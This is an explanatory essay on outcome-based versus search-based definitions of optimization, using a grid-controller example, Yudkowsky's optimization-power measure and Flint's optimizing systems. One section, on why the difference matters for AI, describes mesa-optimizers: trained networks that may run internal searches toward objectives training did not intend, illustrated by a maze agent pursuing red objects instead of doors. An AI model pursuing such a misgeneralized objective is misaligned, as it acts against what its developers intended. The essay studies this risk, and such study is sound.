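# Optimization defined by outcomes and optimization defined by internal search

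## Two meanings of "optimizer"

Optimization is the task of finding, among many options, one that scores well by some measure. A satnav does this when it looks for the fastest route home, and so does an engineer who tries out wing shapes to find the one with the least drag. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI), especially its risks, also use the word "optimizer" for things that nobody built for this task, including trained AI models and living organisms. They use the word in two senses, and a system can be an optimizer in one sense but not the other.

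Under the *outcome-based definition*, a system optimizes if it reliably brings about a narrow set of outcomes from many starting points and despite disturbances. Under the *search-based definition*, a system optimizes only if it internally searches a space of candidates for those that score well on an objective it represents. Someone who wants to know what a system will bring about can apply the outcome-based definition without examining its internals. The search-based definition is for someone who wants to know how the system works, and applying it requires examining those internals.

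Many everyday words have the same ambiguity. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses honesty as an example. A person may be called honest because they tend to tell the truth or because they value telling it. The two usually go together, so one word covers both. But a con artist who tells the truth for years to win somebody's trust is honest only in the first sense.

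"Outcome-based definition" refers to a family of definitions that differ in how they spell out "reliably" and "narrow". *Defining optimization*, a wiki page of the research group Dovetail, reports that no formal definition of an optimizing system has gained acceptance, and that people tend to feel they "know it when they see it".

### Terms from machine learning

An *objective function* assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. For a delivery round, the options are the possible orders of the stops, and the number might be the negative of the distance driven in kilometres. Engineers often reverse the sign and call the result a *loss*, which they try to minimize. The function only ranks the options, so finding a good one requires a separate procedure.

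*Search* is the most direct such procedure. It generates candidates, scores them, and chooses among them by score. A search can go through every candidate, which soon becomes impractical as their number grows, or it can use the scores so far to decide where to look next. For example, a chess program searches when it plays out possible continuations before each move. A search is *internal* if it runs inside the system under discussion, rather than one the designer ran while building the system.

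A *policy* is the rule by which an agent (anything that acts in an environment, step after step) maps what it has observed to what it does. Two agents can have the same policy even if their programs share no code. One may use a *lookup table*, which lists an action for each input, while the other runs a long computation for every action.

A *neural network* is the kind of program behind nearly all current AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes it as layers of connected nodes, loosely inspired by the neurons of a brain. As data passes through the layers, the network turns it into more abstract representations. In an image model, the first layers may respond to edges and the deeper ones to faces. Each connection has a numerical strength called a *weight*.

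*Training* is the process that sets the weights. The network produces outputs for many examples, an objective function scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the score. So training is itself a search through possible settings of the weights. It selects weights that score well, and the finished network uses whatever method those weights implement, without anyone having written that method down.

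The *training distribution* is the range of situations the training examples came from. For a network that learned to read handwriting from English letters, a Polish letter is *off distribution*. High scores in training don't guarantee that the network will read it well, because training did not correct its mistakes on such inputs.

Finally, a *forward pass* is one run of a network from input to output. Poole and Mackworth's textbook, in the section *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks*, writes it as a chain of functions,

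$$f(x) = f_n(f_{n-1}(\dots f_2(f_1(x)))),$$

where each $f_i$ is a layer and $n$, the number of layers, is the network's depth. In a network of this plain kind the depth is the same for every input, so a hard question gets no more layers than an easy one. A language model runs one forward pass for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes.

### Two controllers on one grid

This example uses a five-by-five grid with no walls inside it. The goal is the centre cell. A marker starts in any of the other 24 cells, and a controller moves it up, right, down or left, one cell at a time. No starting cell is more than four moves from the centre.

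Controller A stores a map of the grid and the position of the goal. Before each step it runs a *breadth-first search*. Starting from the marker's current cell, it lists the cells one move away, then the cells two moves away, and so on until it finds the goal. It traces the route back, makes the first move on that route, discards the rest, and searches again from the next cell. If A always tries the moves in the order up, right, down, left, then from the top left corner it checks the ten cells within three moves (counting the corner itself), begins on the five cells four moves away, and finds the goal at the third of them. It checks thirteen cells in total to choose its first move, which is to the right.

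Controller B has no map, and its program contains no description of the goal. It has a table with 24 entries, one for each starting cell, and it makes the move that it finds there:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | right | right | down | down | down |
| **Row 2** | right | right | down | down | down |
| **Row 3** | right | right | (goal) | left | left |
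| **Row 4** | up | up | up | up | up |
| **Row 5** | up | up | up | up | up |

B's table stores exactly the moves that A works out. Because 16 of the 24 cells have two equally good first moves, $2^{16}$, or 65,536, different tables would bring the marker to the centre by a shortest route from every cell. Only this one agrees with the order in which A tries moves, so the two controllers follow the same path from every starting cell. Running all 24 starts takes 60 moves in total, for which A performs 60 searches and B reads 60 table entries.

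An observer who sees only the marker cannot tell A from B. Both controllers must therefore get the same verdict under the outcome-based definition, and the natural verdict is that both optimize, because the marker ends up in one particular cell out of 25 wherever it starts. Under the search-based definition, only A optimizes, because it generates candidate routes, tests them against a stored goal and picks a shortest one. An engineer may well have filled in B's table by running A and copying its moves, in which case search helped produce B, but B does not search when it moves the marker.

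A and B match only on this grid with this goal, because B's table has no entry that depends on a wall or on a goal in another cell.

### Where the two meanings come from

The distinction between studying a goal-seeking thing from outside and from inside long predates the present debate. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called the study of an object's outputs and their relation to its inputs "behavioristic", and the study of its internal organisation "functional". According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when an anti-aircraft shell arrived. The essay became central to the founding of cybernetics, a science of complex systems that flourished from soon after the war into the 1960s.

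Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to describe purpose in machines without implying that a future state causes a present one, so they turned to negative feedback. In the sense they cared about most, a thing behaves purposefully if the gap between its present state and some final state steers what it does next. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism has a purpose of its own, but a clock does not, because its orderly running is not directed towards any particular final condition. A and B arguably both behave purposefully, since each reads the marker's current cell before every move and so corrects its course if somebody shifts the marker midway. Rosenblueth and colleagues also held that the same behavioristic analysis applies to machines and living organisms, while a functional study shows deep differences between them.

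Later writers on AI turned these two kinds of study into rival accounts of what an optimizer is. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measured optimization by how small a share of the possible outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the search-based definition and held that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its input-output behaviour. In 2020, Alex Flint used outcomes to define an *optimizing system* as a whole physical system that tends towards a small set of target states from a larger set of starting states, despite perturbations. Both meanings are still in use, often without a qualifier to distinguish them.

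### Why the difference matters for AI

Most of what people know about an AI model comes from watching what it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, describes behavioural evaluation as the default way to assess such systems. Behavioural evaluation measures a model's outputs on inputs held back from training. It is fast and takes few resources, since it only involves running the model and comparing its outputs with reference answers. Studying the internals takes far more time and requires access to the numbers that the layers pass to one another, which people outside the developing company often lack. The inner workings of current models remain poorly understood, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

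Behavioural tests do not settle the point on which A and B differ. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical input-output behaviour may run radically different computations, and that one may rely on features that hold up in new conditions while the other relies on brittle shortcuts.

Yet one of the best-known arguments about AI risk is about internal search. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training, which is a search for weights that score well, might find weights that make the network run a search of its own. They call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, using "optimizer" in the search-based sense. Nobody directly chooses the objective of the network's search. Training only favours objectives that lead to high scores on the training distribution, and more than one objective may do that.

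One illustration is an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. All the doors in training happen to be red, so an agent that aims for doors and an agent that aims for red things earn the same reward, and training does not favor either. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the door, or it may fail altogether. It may also navigate as skilfully as ever but go to the red objects. This last case is worrying because the agent's abilities have carried over to the new situation but its objective is wrong.

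Someone who watches the agent only in the red-door mazes cannot tell which of the two objectives it has, or whether it searches at all, since it might use something more like B's table. Applying the argument to an actual model requires inferring how the model works from what it does.

*Defining optimization* says that powerful AI systems become dangerous through their ability to "strongly optimize their environment", which a system could do with or without an internal search. But the maze argument is a prediction about situations that nobody has tested yet, and there the mechanism may be decisive. If an agent computes its actions from an objective, knowing the objective helps predict what it will do in a new maze. If it works from stored responses, predicting its behavior requires knowing which responses it stored and how it extends them to new cases.

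*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* states the missing step as a conjecture, without proving it. The conjecture is that an agent that tends to achieve its goal will have explicit optimization inside it, given certain assumptions, perhaps that the goals are complicated enough and the environment is diverse enough. The essay also raises the question of how much "cached optimization" a collection of heuristics could hold. Its example is a maze-solver that might be using good heuristics or running a search, with the same behaviour either way. One reader objected in the comments that the two kinds of solver would behave the same in the mazes used for training and testing, but differently somewhere outside them. If that is right, experimenters could learn something about a system's internals by changing its environment and observing its behaviour.

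## Optimization measured by how unlikely the result is

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* turns the outcome-based definition into a number. The calculation starts from a list of possible outcomes and a *preference ordering*, which ranks them from worst to best and allows ties. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system achieved, and divide by the number of all outcomes. The smaller this share, the more the system has achieved. Because interesting shares are often tiny, Yudkowsky takes a logarithm:

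$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{|\{y \in \Omega : y \succeq x\}|}{|\Omega|}$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of outcomes, $x$ is the one achieved, and $y \succeq x$ means that $y$ is at least as good as $x$. *Optimization power* is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as $x$. With eight outcomes and no ties, the best one scores 3 bits, the second best 2 bits and the worst 0. If only one in a million outcomes is at least as good as $x$, then $x$ scores 19.9 bits.

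On the five-by-five grid, the outcome is the cell where the marker ends up, and the ordering ranks the centre above the other 24 cells, which tie. Only one cell in 25 is as good as the centre, so controllers A and B each score $\log_2 25$, or about 4.64 bits. The score doesn't depend on how a controller chose its moves, so A gets no extra credit for searching.

One reader of the post objected that finding the highest peak among many hills seems to take a more powerful optimizer than climbing a single hill. Yet both results measure the same number of bits if an equal share of each landscape is at least as high as the point reached. Yudkowsky replied that effort is a separate matter, because one kind of search may get stuck where another succeeds immediately.

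### What the number depends on

The score depends on what the person calculating it counts as a separate outcome. If the only outcomes on the grid are "centre" and "not centre", the controllers score 1 bit instead of 4.64. Adding bad outcomes that nobody would choose raises the score. For example, a program that has to print the smallest non-negative whole number will print 0. It scores 33.2 bits if it has room for ten digits and 66.4 bits if it has room for twenty, though the task is no harder.

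Counting outcomes also treats them all as equally likely. Yudkowsky describes the score more generally as how improbable it would be to do this well without optimization. That requires a *baseline*, which gives the probability of each outcome in the absence of optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) writes the score as minus the logarithm of the baseline probability of doing at least as well.

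The uniform baseline on the grid is a little odd, since a marker that moves one cell at a time can't jump to a random cell. An alternative is to let the marker take $d$ random steps, where $d$ is the number of moves in the shortest route. Each of the four directions is equally likely, and a step into the outer wall leaves the marker where it is. The marker can arrive in $d$ steps only by following a shortest route, so its chance of arriving is the number of shortest routes divided by $4^d$.

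| Starting cell | Number of such cells | Moves to the centre | Chance of arriving at random | Bits for A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the centre | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 2.00 |
| Diagonal to the centre | 4 | 2 | 2/16 | 3.00 |
| Middle of an outer side | 4 | 2 | 1/16 | 4.00 |
| Between a corner and the middle of a side | 8 | 3 | 3/64 | 4.42 |
| Corner | 4 | 4 | 6/256 | 5.42 |

The average over the 24 starts is 3.87 bits. A and B still get the same score from every start, but a run from a corner now scores much higher than a run from a cell next to the centre. If the random marker walks for a very long time instead, it becomes equally likely to be in any cell, and the score returns to 4.64 bits. If the walk stops when the marker first touches the centre, with no limit on its length, the random marker is certain to get there, so A and B score 0 bits for the same behaviour.

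The score depends just as much on the ordering. If the ordering favours cells far from the centre, the centre is the worst possible result, and both controllers score 0. If a marker has come to rest in row 4, column 2 for no reason, it still scores 4.64 bits under an ordering that ranks this cell first. One can always declare that whatever a system did was its target. *Defining optimization* lists this among its difficult cases and doesn't regard it as a serious threat, but says that a good definition has to clear it up.

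Yudkowsky's answer is that a guess about a system's goal must shorten the description of what the system does by more bits than it takes to state the guess. Naming one of the grid's 25 cells takes 4.64 bits. For a single run, naming the final cell also saves exactly 4.64 bits, so guessing row 4, column 2 gains nothing. But all 24 of A's runs end in the centre, so naming the centre once saves 24 × 4.64, or about 111 bits.

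The guessed goal must also be more useful than rival descriptions. Saying that a coin wants to land heads adds nothing to saying that it always lands heads. Describing a system by its goal is useful when an observer can predict where the system will end up but not the steps it will take. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this criterion depends on what the observer knows. Somebody who has read B's table, or who can run a copy of A, can predict that controller's every move without mentioning a goal. By this criterion, the same controller can therefore count as an optimizer for one observer and not for another.

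### Comparing with a world without the system

A counterfactual variant, which avoids counting outcomes, defines a system as optimizing a function to the extent that the function reaches much higher values than it would if the system didn't exist or did something random. Suppose the function on the grid is minus the marker's distance from the centre. Without a controller, the marker stays where it started, on average 2.5 moves away. With A or B, it ends at distance zero, a gain of 2.5. The gain is 2.4 relative to a marker that has wandered at random for a long time.

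The two comparisons nearly agree on the grid, but they can give very different results elsewhere. In *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), the researcher Alex Altair asks whether removing an optimizer means removing its matter or leaving it there but inactive, and what inactivity would mean for evolution or a forest fire. A commenter proposed replacing the optimizer's output with random noise. This would separate skill from physical power. A paralysed person, for example, would lose no credit for being unable to raise an arm, because random signals from the brain would not raise it either. Altair objected that random output can be very destructive. A car with random controls jerks about and hits things, while a car with no driver stays still. A driver who leaves the car parked has therefore achieved a good deal compared with random controls, but nothing compared with having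 no driver.

The variant also attributes optimization to anything that makes a useful difference, such as a cap that keeps water in a bottle or a liver that keeps its owner alive to earn money. Because a controller acts only once, one side of the comparison has to come from a model of what would have happened otherwise.

### Optimization over a state ordering

Altair later tried to build a general definition on Yudkowsky's measure. *Draft introduction to optimization* (2023) defines optimization as the movement of a system's state, over time, up an ordering of possible states. Altair avoids calling this a preference ordering, because nothing in the system has to represent it. A ball rolling into a crater qualifies, and so does biological evolution. Altair sets aside the definition in Hubinger and colleagues' paper because it restricts the mechanism too much.

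If $p_x$ is the baseline probability of all states that rank at least as high as $x$, the *absolute optimization* of $x$ is $\log_2(1/p_x)$, which is Yudkowsky's score. The *relative optimization* from state $x$ to a later state $y$ is the difference between their scores:

$$\Omega(y \mid x) = \log_2 \frac{p_x}{p_y}$$

The difference in bits between the final and starting states is positive if the state has moved up the ordering, negative if it has moved down, and zero if it has stayed level. Suppose the ordering ranks cells by closeness to the centre, with a uniform baseline. Five of the 25 cells are within one move of the centre, so a marker that moves to the centre from an adjacent cell gains $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. A marker that moves there from a corner gains the full 4.64 bits.

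These numbers depend on when one measures. After one move from a corner, A's marker is still three moves from the centre. Since 21 cells are at least that close, A has gained only 0.25 bits. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) objects that the choice of moment is often arbitrary, and that an ordering gives no way to average over a whole run. Its more basic objection is that an ordering cannot in general rank uncertain prospects. An ordering leaves out *how much* better each outcome is, so it cannot determine whether a sure second-best result beats an even chance of the best and the worst.

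Averaging the bits does not solve the problem. *Optimisation Measures* (mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) gives an example with three equally likely outcomes of utility 0, 3 and 4, where *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is. One action always yields the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 3. Two of the three outcomes are at least that good, so the action scores 0.58 bits. Another action yields the best or the worst outcome with equal chance. Its expected utility is only 2, but it averages 0.79 bits. The second action therefore scores higher, even though an agent maximising expected utility would choose the first.

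### Utility as description length

John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, brings utilities in from the start. The construction uses a fact from information theory: the most economical code gives short descriptions to likely states and long ones to unlikely states, with $-\log_2 P(x)$ bits for a state of probability $P(x)$. For a finite set of states, any utility function $u$ can be turned into a probability distribution:

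$$P(x) = \frac{2^{u(x)}}{\sum_{y} 2^{u(y)}}$$

This distribution assigns high probability to states with high utility, whether or not those states are likely to occur, so the matching code gives them short descriptions. An agent that maximizes expected utility therefore also minimizes the average length of the world's description. If the utility of a cell on the grid is minus its distance from the centre, the sum comes to 6.25. The centre then takes 2.64 bits to describe, and each step away from it adds one bit, up to 6.64 in the corners. When A moves the marker from a corner to the centre, it shortens the description by 4 bits.

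The average length is the sum of two parts, one measuring how unpredictable the state is and the other measuring how far its actual distribution is from $P$. Wentworth interprets this to mean that any utility maximizer makes the world look like a particular model. This interpretation describes results, and it fits B as well as A.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out a flaw in using this measure for optimization, however. The number of bits saved equals the amount of utility gained, so doubling every utility turns A's 4 bits into 8 without changing the agent's choices. The unit is therefore arbitrary, unlike Yudkowsky's bits once the baseline and ordering are fixed.

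mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a measure that uses utilities and avoids such defects. They required, among other things, that rescaling or shifting the utilities should not change it, that it should rise whenever expected utility rises, and that the score of a gamble should be the average of the scores of its outcomes. They proved that any measure that meets their six formal conditions is merely expected utility, with the zero set at the default and some choice of unit. Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which they also present, drops the averaging condition. It asks how small a disturbance of the default would have been enough to do at least as well, so wasted motion earns nothing.

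None of these measures reflects the work involved. A reader of Wentworth's post imagined ten heavy rocks and a wall with ten rows of ten cubby-holes. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row, and another wants them in the top row. Each wants one arrangement out of some 17 trillion, or about 44 bits, but the top row takes far more lifting. Wentworth replied that the energy has other uses, and that the calculation should include what the rest of the world loses when someone uses it to lift rocks. That seems right, but it means the bits for the wall alone are a poor measure of difficulty.

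### Skill, luck and an easy environment

A marker that moves at random and happens to stop in the centre scores 4.64 bits under the uniform baseline, the same as A. So does a marker that slides to the centre without any controller because the tray has a dip there. The scores are equal because they depend only on where the marker stops. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post and on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* made the same point with wealth, which also lets people reach unlikely goals, and with tacos, which are easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert.

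Yudkowsky treats a high score as evidence that an optimizer was at work. Another commenter pointed out that this depends on how likely the result is with an optimizer compared with how likely it is without one. If any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence *against* an optimizer, even though chance alone would do this well only once in 1,024 tries.

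Averaging the score over many starting states removes most of the effect of luck. A marker that ends in a random cell scores 4.64 bits one time in 25 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.19 bits. A and B score 4.64 bits every time. Under the random-step baseline, the chance of reaching the centre from all 24 starts is about one in $10^{28}$.

But the tray with the dip also succeeds from every start. To discount an easy environment, we have to subtract what would have happened anyway. Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) suggests subtracting the average relative optimization over a set of starting states from the relative optimization of one run. The result depends on what varies between those states. If only the marker's position varies, A gets little credit for its reliability, because its runs are compared with its own average. Its run from a corner scores 0.79 bits above that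 average, and its run from next to the centre scores 1.54 bits below. If the set also includes states with a scrambled controller, the average drops on the flat grid, and runs with a working controller score above it on average. On the tray with the dip, scrambling the controller changes nothing, so a working controller earns no credit on average.

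## Optimization as robust convergence to a target

Yudkowsky's score and related scores measure how unlikely a system's result is. Alex Flint's definition of an optimizing system depends instead on whether the system would still reach its target if someone interfered with it along the way.

The definition starts from a *configuration space*, the set of all states the system can be in. Within it lies a *basin of attraction*, a set of states from which the system tends towards a much smaller *target set*. A *perturbation* is a change to the system while it runs. An *optimizing system* tends towards its target set from anywhere in the basin, and continues to do so despite perturbations. If a rule $\varphi$ takes each state to the next one, a strict version of the convergence requirement is

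$$\text{for every } s \in B \text{ there is an } N \text{ such that } \varphi^t(s) \in T \text{ for all } t \ge N,$$

where $B$ is the basin, $T$ is the target set and $\varphi^t(s)$ is the state $t$ steps after $s$. Flint asks only for a tendency, so a system can also qualify if it keeps getting closer to the target without ever quite arriving.

### A program that recovers from interference

Flint's first example is a program that computes the square root of two. It uses the function $f(x) = (x^2-2)^2$, which is zero at $\sqrt2$ and $-\sqrt2$ and positive everywhere else. The program stores an estimate $x$ and improves it by *gradient descent*, which means that it computes the slope of $f$ at $x$ and moves a short way downhill:

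$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \eta f'(x) = x - 4\eta\,x(x^2-2)$$

The number $\eta$ sets the step size. With $\eta = 0.05$ the rule becomes $x_{\text{new}} = 1.4x - 0.2x^3$. Starting from 1, the estimate is correct to four decimal places after seven steps. The last column of the table shows what happens if somebody overwrites the estimate with 2 after the third step.

| Step | Undisturbed run | Disturbed run |
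|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 1 | 1.2000 | 1.2000 |
| 2 | 1.3344 | 1.3344 |
| 3 | 1.3929 | 1.3929, then overwritten with 2 |
| 4 | 1.4096 | 1.2000 |
| 5 | 1.4133 | 1.3344 |
| 6 | 1.4140 | 1.3929 |
| 7 | 1.4142 | 1.4096 |

The step from 2 happens to land on 1.2, the estimate after the first step, so the disturbed run repeats the earlier values and finishes three steps late with the same answer. Flint points out that this is unusual. Overwriting a variable in the middle of an ordinary program will usually cause a crash or a wrong answer, unless the variable would not have been used again.

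Flint takes the configuration space to be all the physical states of the computer, not just the possible values of $x$. The basin then contains the states in which a working computer is running this program, and the target set contains those in which its memory holds $\sqrt2$ as precisely as the machine can store it.

### The edge of the basin

Flint writes that the first estimate can be any number whatsoever. With a fixed step size, that is not so:

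| Starting estimate | Next estimates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | stays at 0 |
| −1 | −1.2, −1.3344 | approaches $-\sqrt2$ |
| 3 | −1.2, −1.3344 | approaches $-\sqrt2$ |
| 3.4 | −3.10, 1.62 | approaches $\sqrt2$ |
| 3.5 | −3.675, 4.78, −15.17 | grows without limit |

The program stays at zero because $f$ has a local peak there, so the slope is zero. Any slight change to the estimate would start it moving. Large estimates fail because the slope is so steep that the program jumps over both roots to the other side of zero. At the edge of the basin, it lands exactly as far from zero as it started, so $1.4 - 0.2x^2 = -1$, which gives $x = \sqrt{12}$, or about 3.46. Estimates beyond that edge move further from zero with each step.

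*The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) studies gradient descent on the same function in rescaled form. In the units used here, the basin's edge lies at $\sqrt{2 + 1/(2\eta)}$. Smaller steps therefore move the edge outward, to 7.2 for $\eta = 0.01$ and 22.4 for $\eta = 0.001$, but no fixed step size makes the basin cover the whole number line. Hofmann also observes that the sign of the starting estimate doesn't always decide which root the program finds. With $\eta = 0.05$, positive starts below 2.65 lead to $\sqrt2$, those between 2.65 and 3.32 lead to $-\sqrt2$, and the two outcomes keep alternating in ever thinner bands up to 3.46. A start exactly on a boundary between bands leads to zero.

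If the target set contains both roots, all these bands belong to the basin. If it contains only $\sqrt2$, the basin is split into separate pieces, and a perturbation from 2 to 3 keeps the program from reaching the target, although one from 2 to 3.4 does not. A basin therefore need not be a simple region around the target, and we may not be able to predict from the size of a perturbation whether the system will recover.

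Step sizes above 0.125 cause another kind of failure. With $\eta = 0.15$, a run from 1 settles into alternating between about 1.03 and 1.61, and returns to this pattern after small disturbances. The program still contains the same function $f$, whose lowest points are the two roots, but it robustly tends towards states that don't minimize $f$. Under Flint's definition, the target set depends on how the system behaves, so one can't simply read it off the objective in the code.

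### Flint's measures, and why they concern whole systems

Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree and proposes three ways to describe an optimizing system. One is *robustness*, which is how many kinds of perturbation the system can absorb and how large they can be. The square-root program is robust to changes in its estimate but not to most changes in its code. A self-driving car may be robust to being moved to another part of the road, but not to damage to the memory that holds its software.

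*Duality* is how cleanly the system divides into a part that does the optimizing and a part it acts on. A robot that moves a vase is highly dualistic. It can still move the vase after many changes to the vase or the room, but a tiny change to the robot may make it fail.

*Retargetability* is whether a microscopic physical change can give the system a new target while leaving it just as robust. Changing a few memory cells in the robot may make it take the vase somewhere else. In the square-root program, replacing the 2 in $f$ with a 3 makes the estimate converge to $\sqrt3$.

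A tree scores low on duality and in the middle on retargetability. Flint imagines one in a sealed cube of soil and air, 100 metres on each side. The target set contains every state in which the tree is fully grown, whatever shape its branches take. If somebody cuts off a branch, the tree will still grow to its full size, though in a different shape, and even a tree cut at the base may grow a new trunk. Changing the shape of its leaves would require altering the DNA in all its cells.

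No part of the cube is clearly the optimizer. Natural selection may explain where the seed came from, but it doesn't make this particular tree grow. The DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell, and the cell needs supplies from the tree's roots and leaves. Flint concludes that the question of which part is the optimizer has no answer here, much as it makes no sense to ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting, so the definition covers the whole system. Flint also drew on work by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant about the problems caused by drawing a sharp line between an agent and the world it is part of.

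The resulting class is broad. Flint includes the tree but excludes a network that identifies faces in images. One reviewer objected that the class mixes very different dangers, since it would include both bacteria that spread through a population and runaway global warming. According to the reviewer, learning sets an agent apart, because it lets the agent steer many possible worlds towards its goal without knowing beforehand which one it is in.

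### House-builders, billiard balls and a satellite

Flint's other main example of an optimizing system is a team of builders constructing a house in a closed chamber, with a blueprint, materials, food and a source of power. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, the builders put it up again the next day. The system can't recover from every disturbance, since the house won't be finished if all the builders die.

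Flint contrasts optimizing systems with balls bouncing around a billiard table. If somebody moves one of the balls while it is rolling, they come to rest in a different arrangement, so Flint finds no target set to which the table returns. This conclusion assumes that the target has to be an arrangement of the balls. If the target set is "all balls at rest", friction brings the table there from every start and after every push, and this set is a tiny share of all the combinations of positions and speeds.

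Flint classifies a satellite in orbit in two conflicting ways. In the list of examples, it is not an optimizing system, because a push puts it into a new orbit and it has no tendency to return to the old one. Later, Flint compares target sets with *attractors*, the sets of states that dynamical systems (systems whose state changes by a fixed rule) settle into, and uses a satellite in orbit as an example of a *limit cycle*, an attractor that consists of a repeating loop. But MathWorld, an online math encyclopedia, describes a limit cycle as a loop that other paths approach over time. A satellite with no friction or engine doesn't approach any orbit. Flint's first classification is correct, because the satellite's motion conserves energy and conservative systems have no attractors.

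Even that conclusion depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A reader pointed out that air drag slows a real satellite in low orbit, so from a wide range of orbits it tends to end up as burnt wreckage on the ground. Air drag is then part of the optimizing system. If the satellite has thrusters that correct its course, it tends towards its intended orbit instead, and air drag is a perturbation.

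### Moving the marker and adding a wall

On the grid, controllers A and B respond to a displaced marker in the same way. After two moves from the top left corner, the marker is in row 1, column 3 under either controller. If somebody then puts it in the bottom right corner, both controllers move it up twice and left twice to the target. Every cell is in the basin, so no single displacement within the grid can stop A or B from bringing the marker to the target.

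A wall between the centre and the cell above it is a harder test. B's routes from six of the 24 starting cells pass through where the wall now stands, so from those cells B pushes the marker against the wall forever. It still succeeds from the other 18. A does no better if its stored map lacks the wall, because it plans the same routes as before. If the map includes the wall, A reaches the centre from all 24 cells, and only the two cells straight above the centre need a longer route.

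B can also recover if somebody changes its entry for row 2, column 3 from "down" to "right". The marker then goes around the wall and B succeeds from every cell, though a run from the top left corner takes six moves instead of four. A needed the new information as much as B did, because search alone did not get it past the wall. A's advantage is that it can work out all the consequences of one new fact about the grid, whereas B relies on somebody else to work them out and edit the table.

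The controllers differ more when the goal moves. To make A send the marker to the top left corner, we only have to change the one position it stores as its goal. To make B send it there by shortest routes, we have to change eleven entries and add a new one for the centre. Both controllers are retargetable by Flint's wording, because a dozen table entries in a computer's memory are still physically microscopic. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* considers several finer measures, including the number of cells changed and the length of the shortest description of the change. If we count changed entries, A is clearly more retargetable than B.

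The same essay suggests that retargetability may reduce robustness, since a disturbance can affect the part that sets the target. The two controllers fit this suggestion. If a fault alters A's stored goal, A takes the marker to the wrong cell from all 24 starts. A fault in one of B's entries spoils only the runs that pass through the corresponding cell, at most ten of the 24.

### Whether the perturbation clause adds anything

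The reviewer who raised the point about learning also called the words "despite perturbations" redundant. A system that stays inside its basin after a perturbation will reach the target by the definition of a basin, and the definition doesn't guarantee that a system pushed outside will do so. Without the redundant words, the definition describes a standard attractor, and Flint agrees that the two concepts are very close.

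The objection is correct for a single push to the state. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* builds the redundancy into its definitions. It uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes by a fixed rule. A pattern of cells is robust for a target within a set of surroundings if it reaches the target in all of them. A later disturbance, such as a collision with a *glider* (a small pattern that travels across the grid), counts as part of the surroundings because the glider is already on its way. The basin of attraction is the largest set of surroundings in which the pattern reaches the target.

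Repeated small pushes can move the estimate in the square-root program from one root to the other, even when a single push of the same size can't. When the estimate is at $\sqrt2$, a single push has to lower it by more than 1.41 to get it past zero and over to the other root. If 0.2 is instead subtracted after every step, the estimate falls to exactly 1 and stays there, because at that point the program adds 0.2 each time. If the amount subtracted is above about 0.22, the program adds too little to offset it, and the estimate drifts past zero. You can't tell from the width of the basin how large the repeated pushes must be.

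Meyer and McGehee (2020) turned this into a measure for systems that change continuously. An attractor's *intensity* is roughly how strong a time-varying push must be to drive the system out of the attractor's basin. They proved that the attractor also survives, in a related form, any permanent change to the system's rule of motion that stays below this intensity. If the state is only the marker's position, a wall is a permanent change to the rule of motion. The result covers smooth systems and doesn't apply directly to the grid, but it shows how a perturbation clause can have content of its own, by specifying how hard and for how long something may disturb the system.

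### Who chooses the states and the target

The definition requires the target set to be small compared with the basin, but their relative size depends on what counts as a state. One commenter showed how to exploit this. Suppose the tray under the grid has ten switches that spring back to "off" after every move. A state now consists of the marker's cell and the switch positions, so there are $25 \times 2^{10}$, or 25,600, states, and both controllers take all of them to a single one. Adding more switches would make the basin as large as one likes, even though they have nothing to do with bringing the marker to the centre.

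The commenter suggested choosing the simplest adequate configuration space, but doubted that this would solve the problem, since observers can disagree about what is simple. Flint's requirement that systems be physical helps a little because it rules out switches that exist only on paper, but physical switches would still count. The Game of Life essay had the same problem. Its first version treated the empty board as an optimizing system because small groups of live cells die out, leaving it empty again. But any finite pattern survives such groups if they are far enough away, so every finite pattern would have qualified, and the essay dropped the example. It leaves open how to measure the size of a set of states.

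Another commenter argued that most of the work is in judging whether a suspected target set is a natural class, and that this judgement depends on what the observer has seen before. A definition from dynamical systems theory, by the mathematician Milnor, partly addresses this problem. It counts a closed set of states as an attractor if a randomly chosen start has a positive chance of leading to it, and if no smaller closed set attracts the same starts, ignoring differences of probability zero. For the square-root program, this excludes zero, since almost no start leads there. It also excludes an arbitrary set such as "$\sqrt2$ or 17", because $\sqrt2$ alone attracts the same starts. However, it allows both $\sqrt2$ alone and the pair of roots, and somebody must choose the configuration space before applying it.

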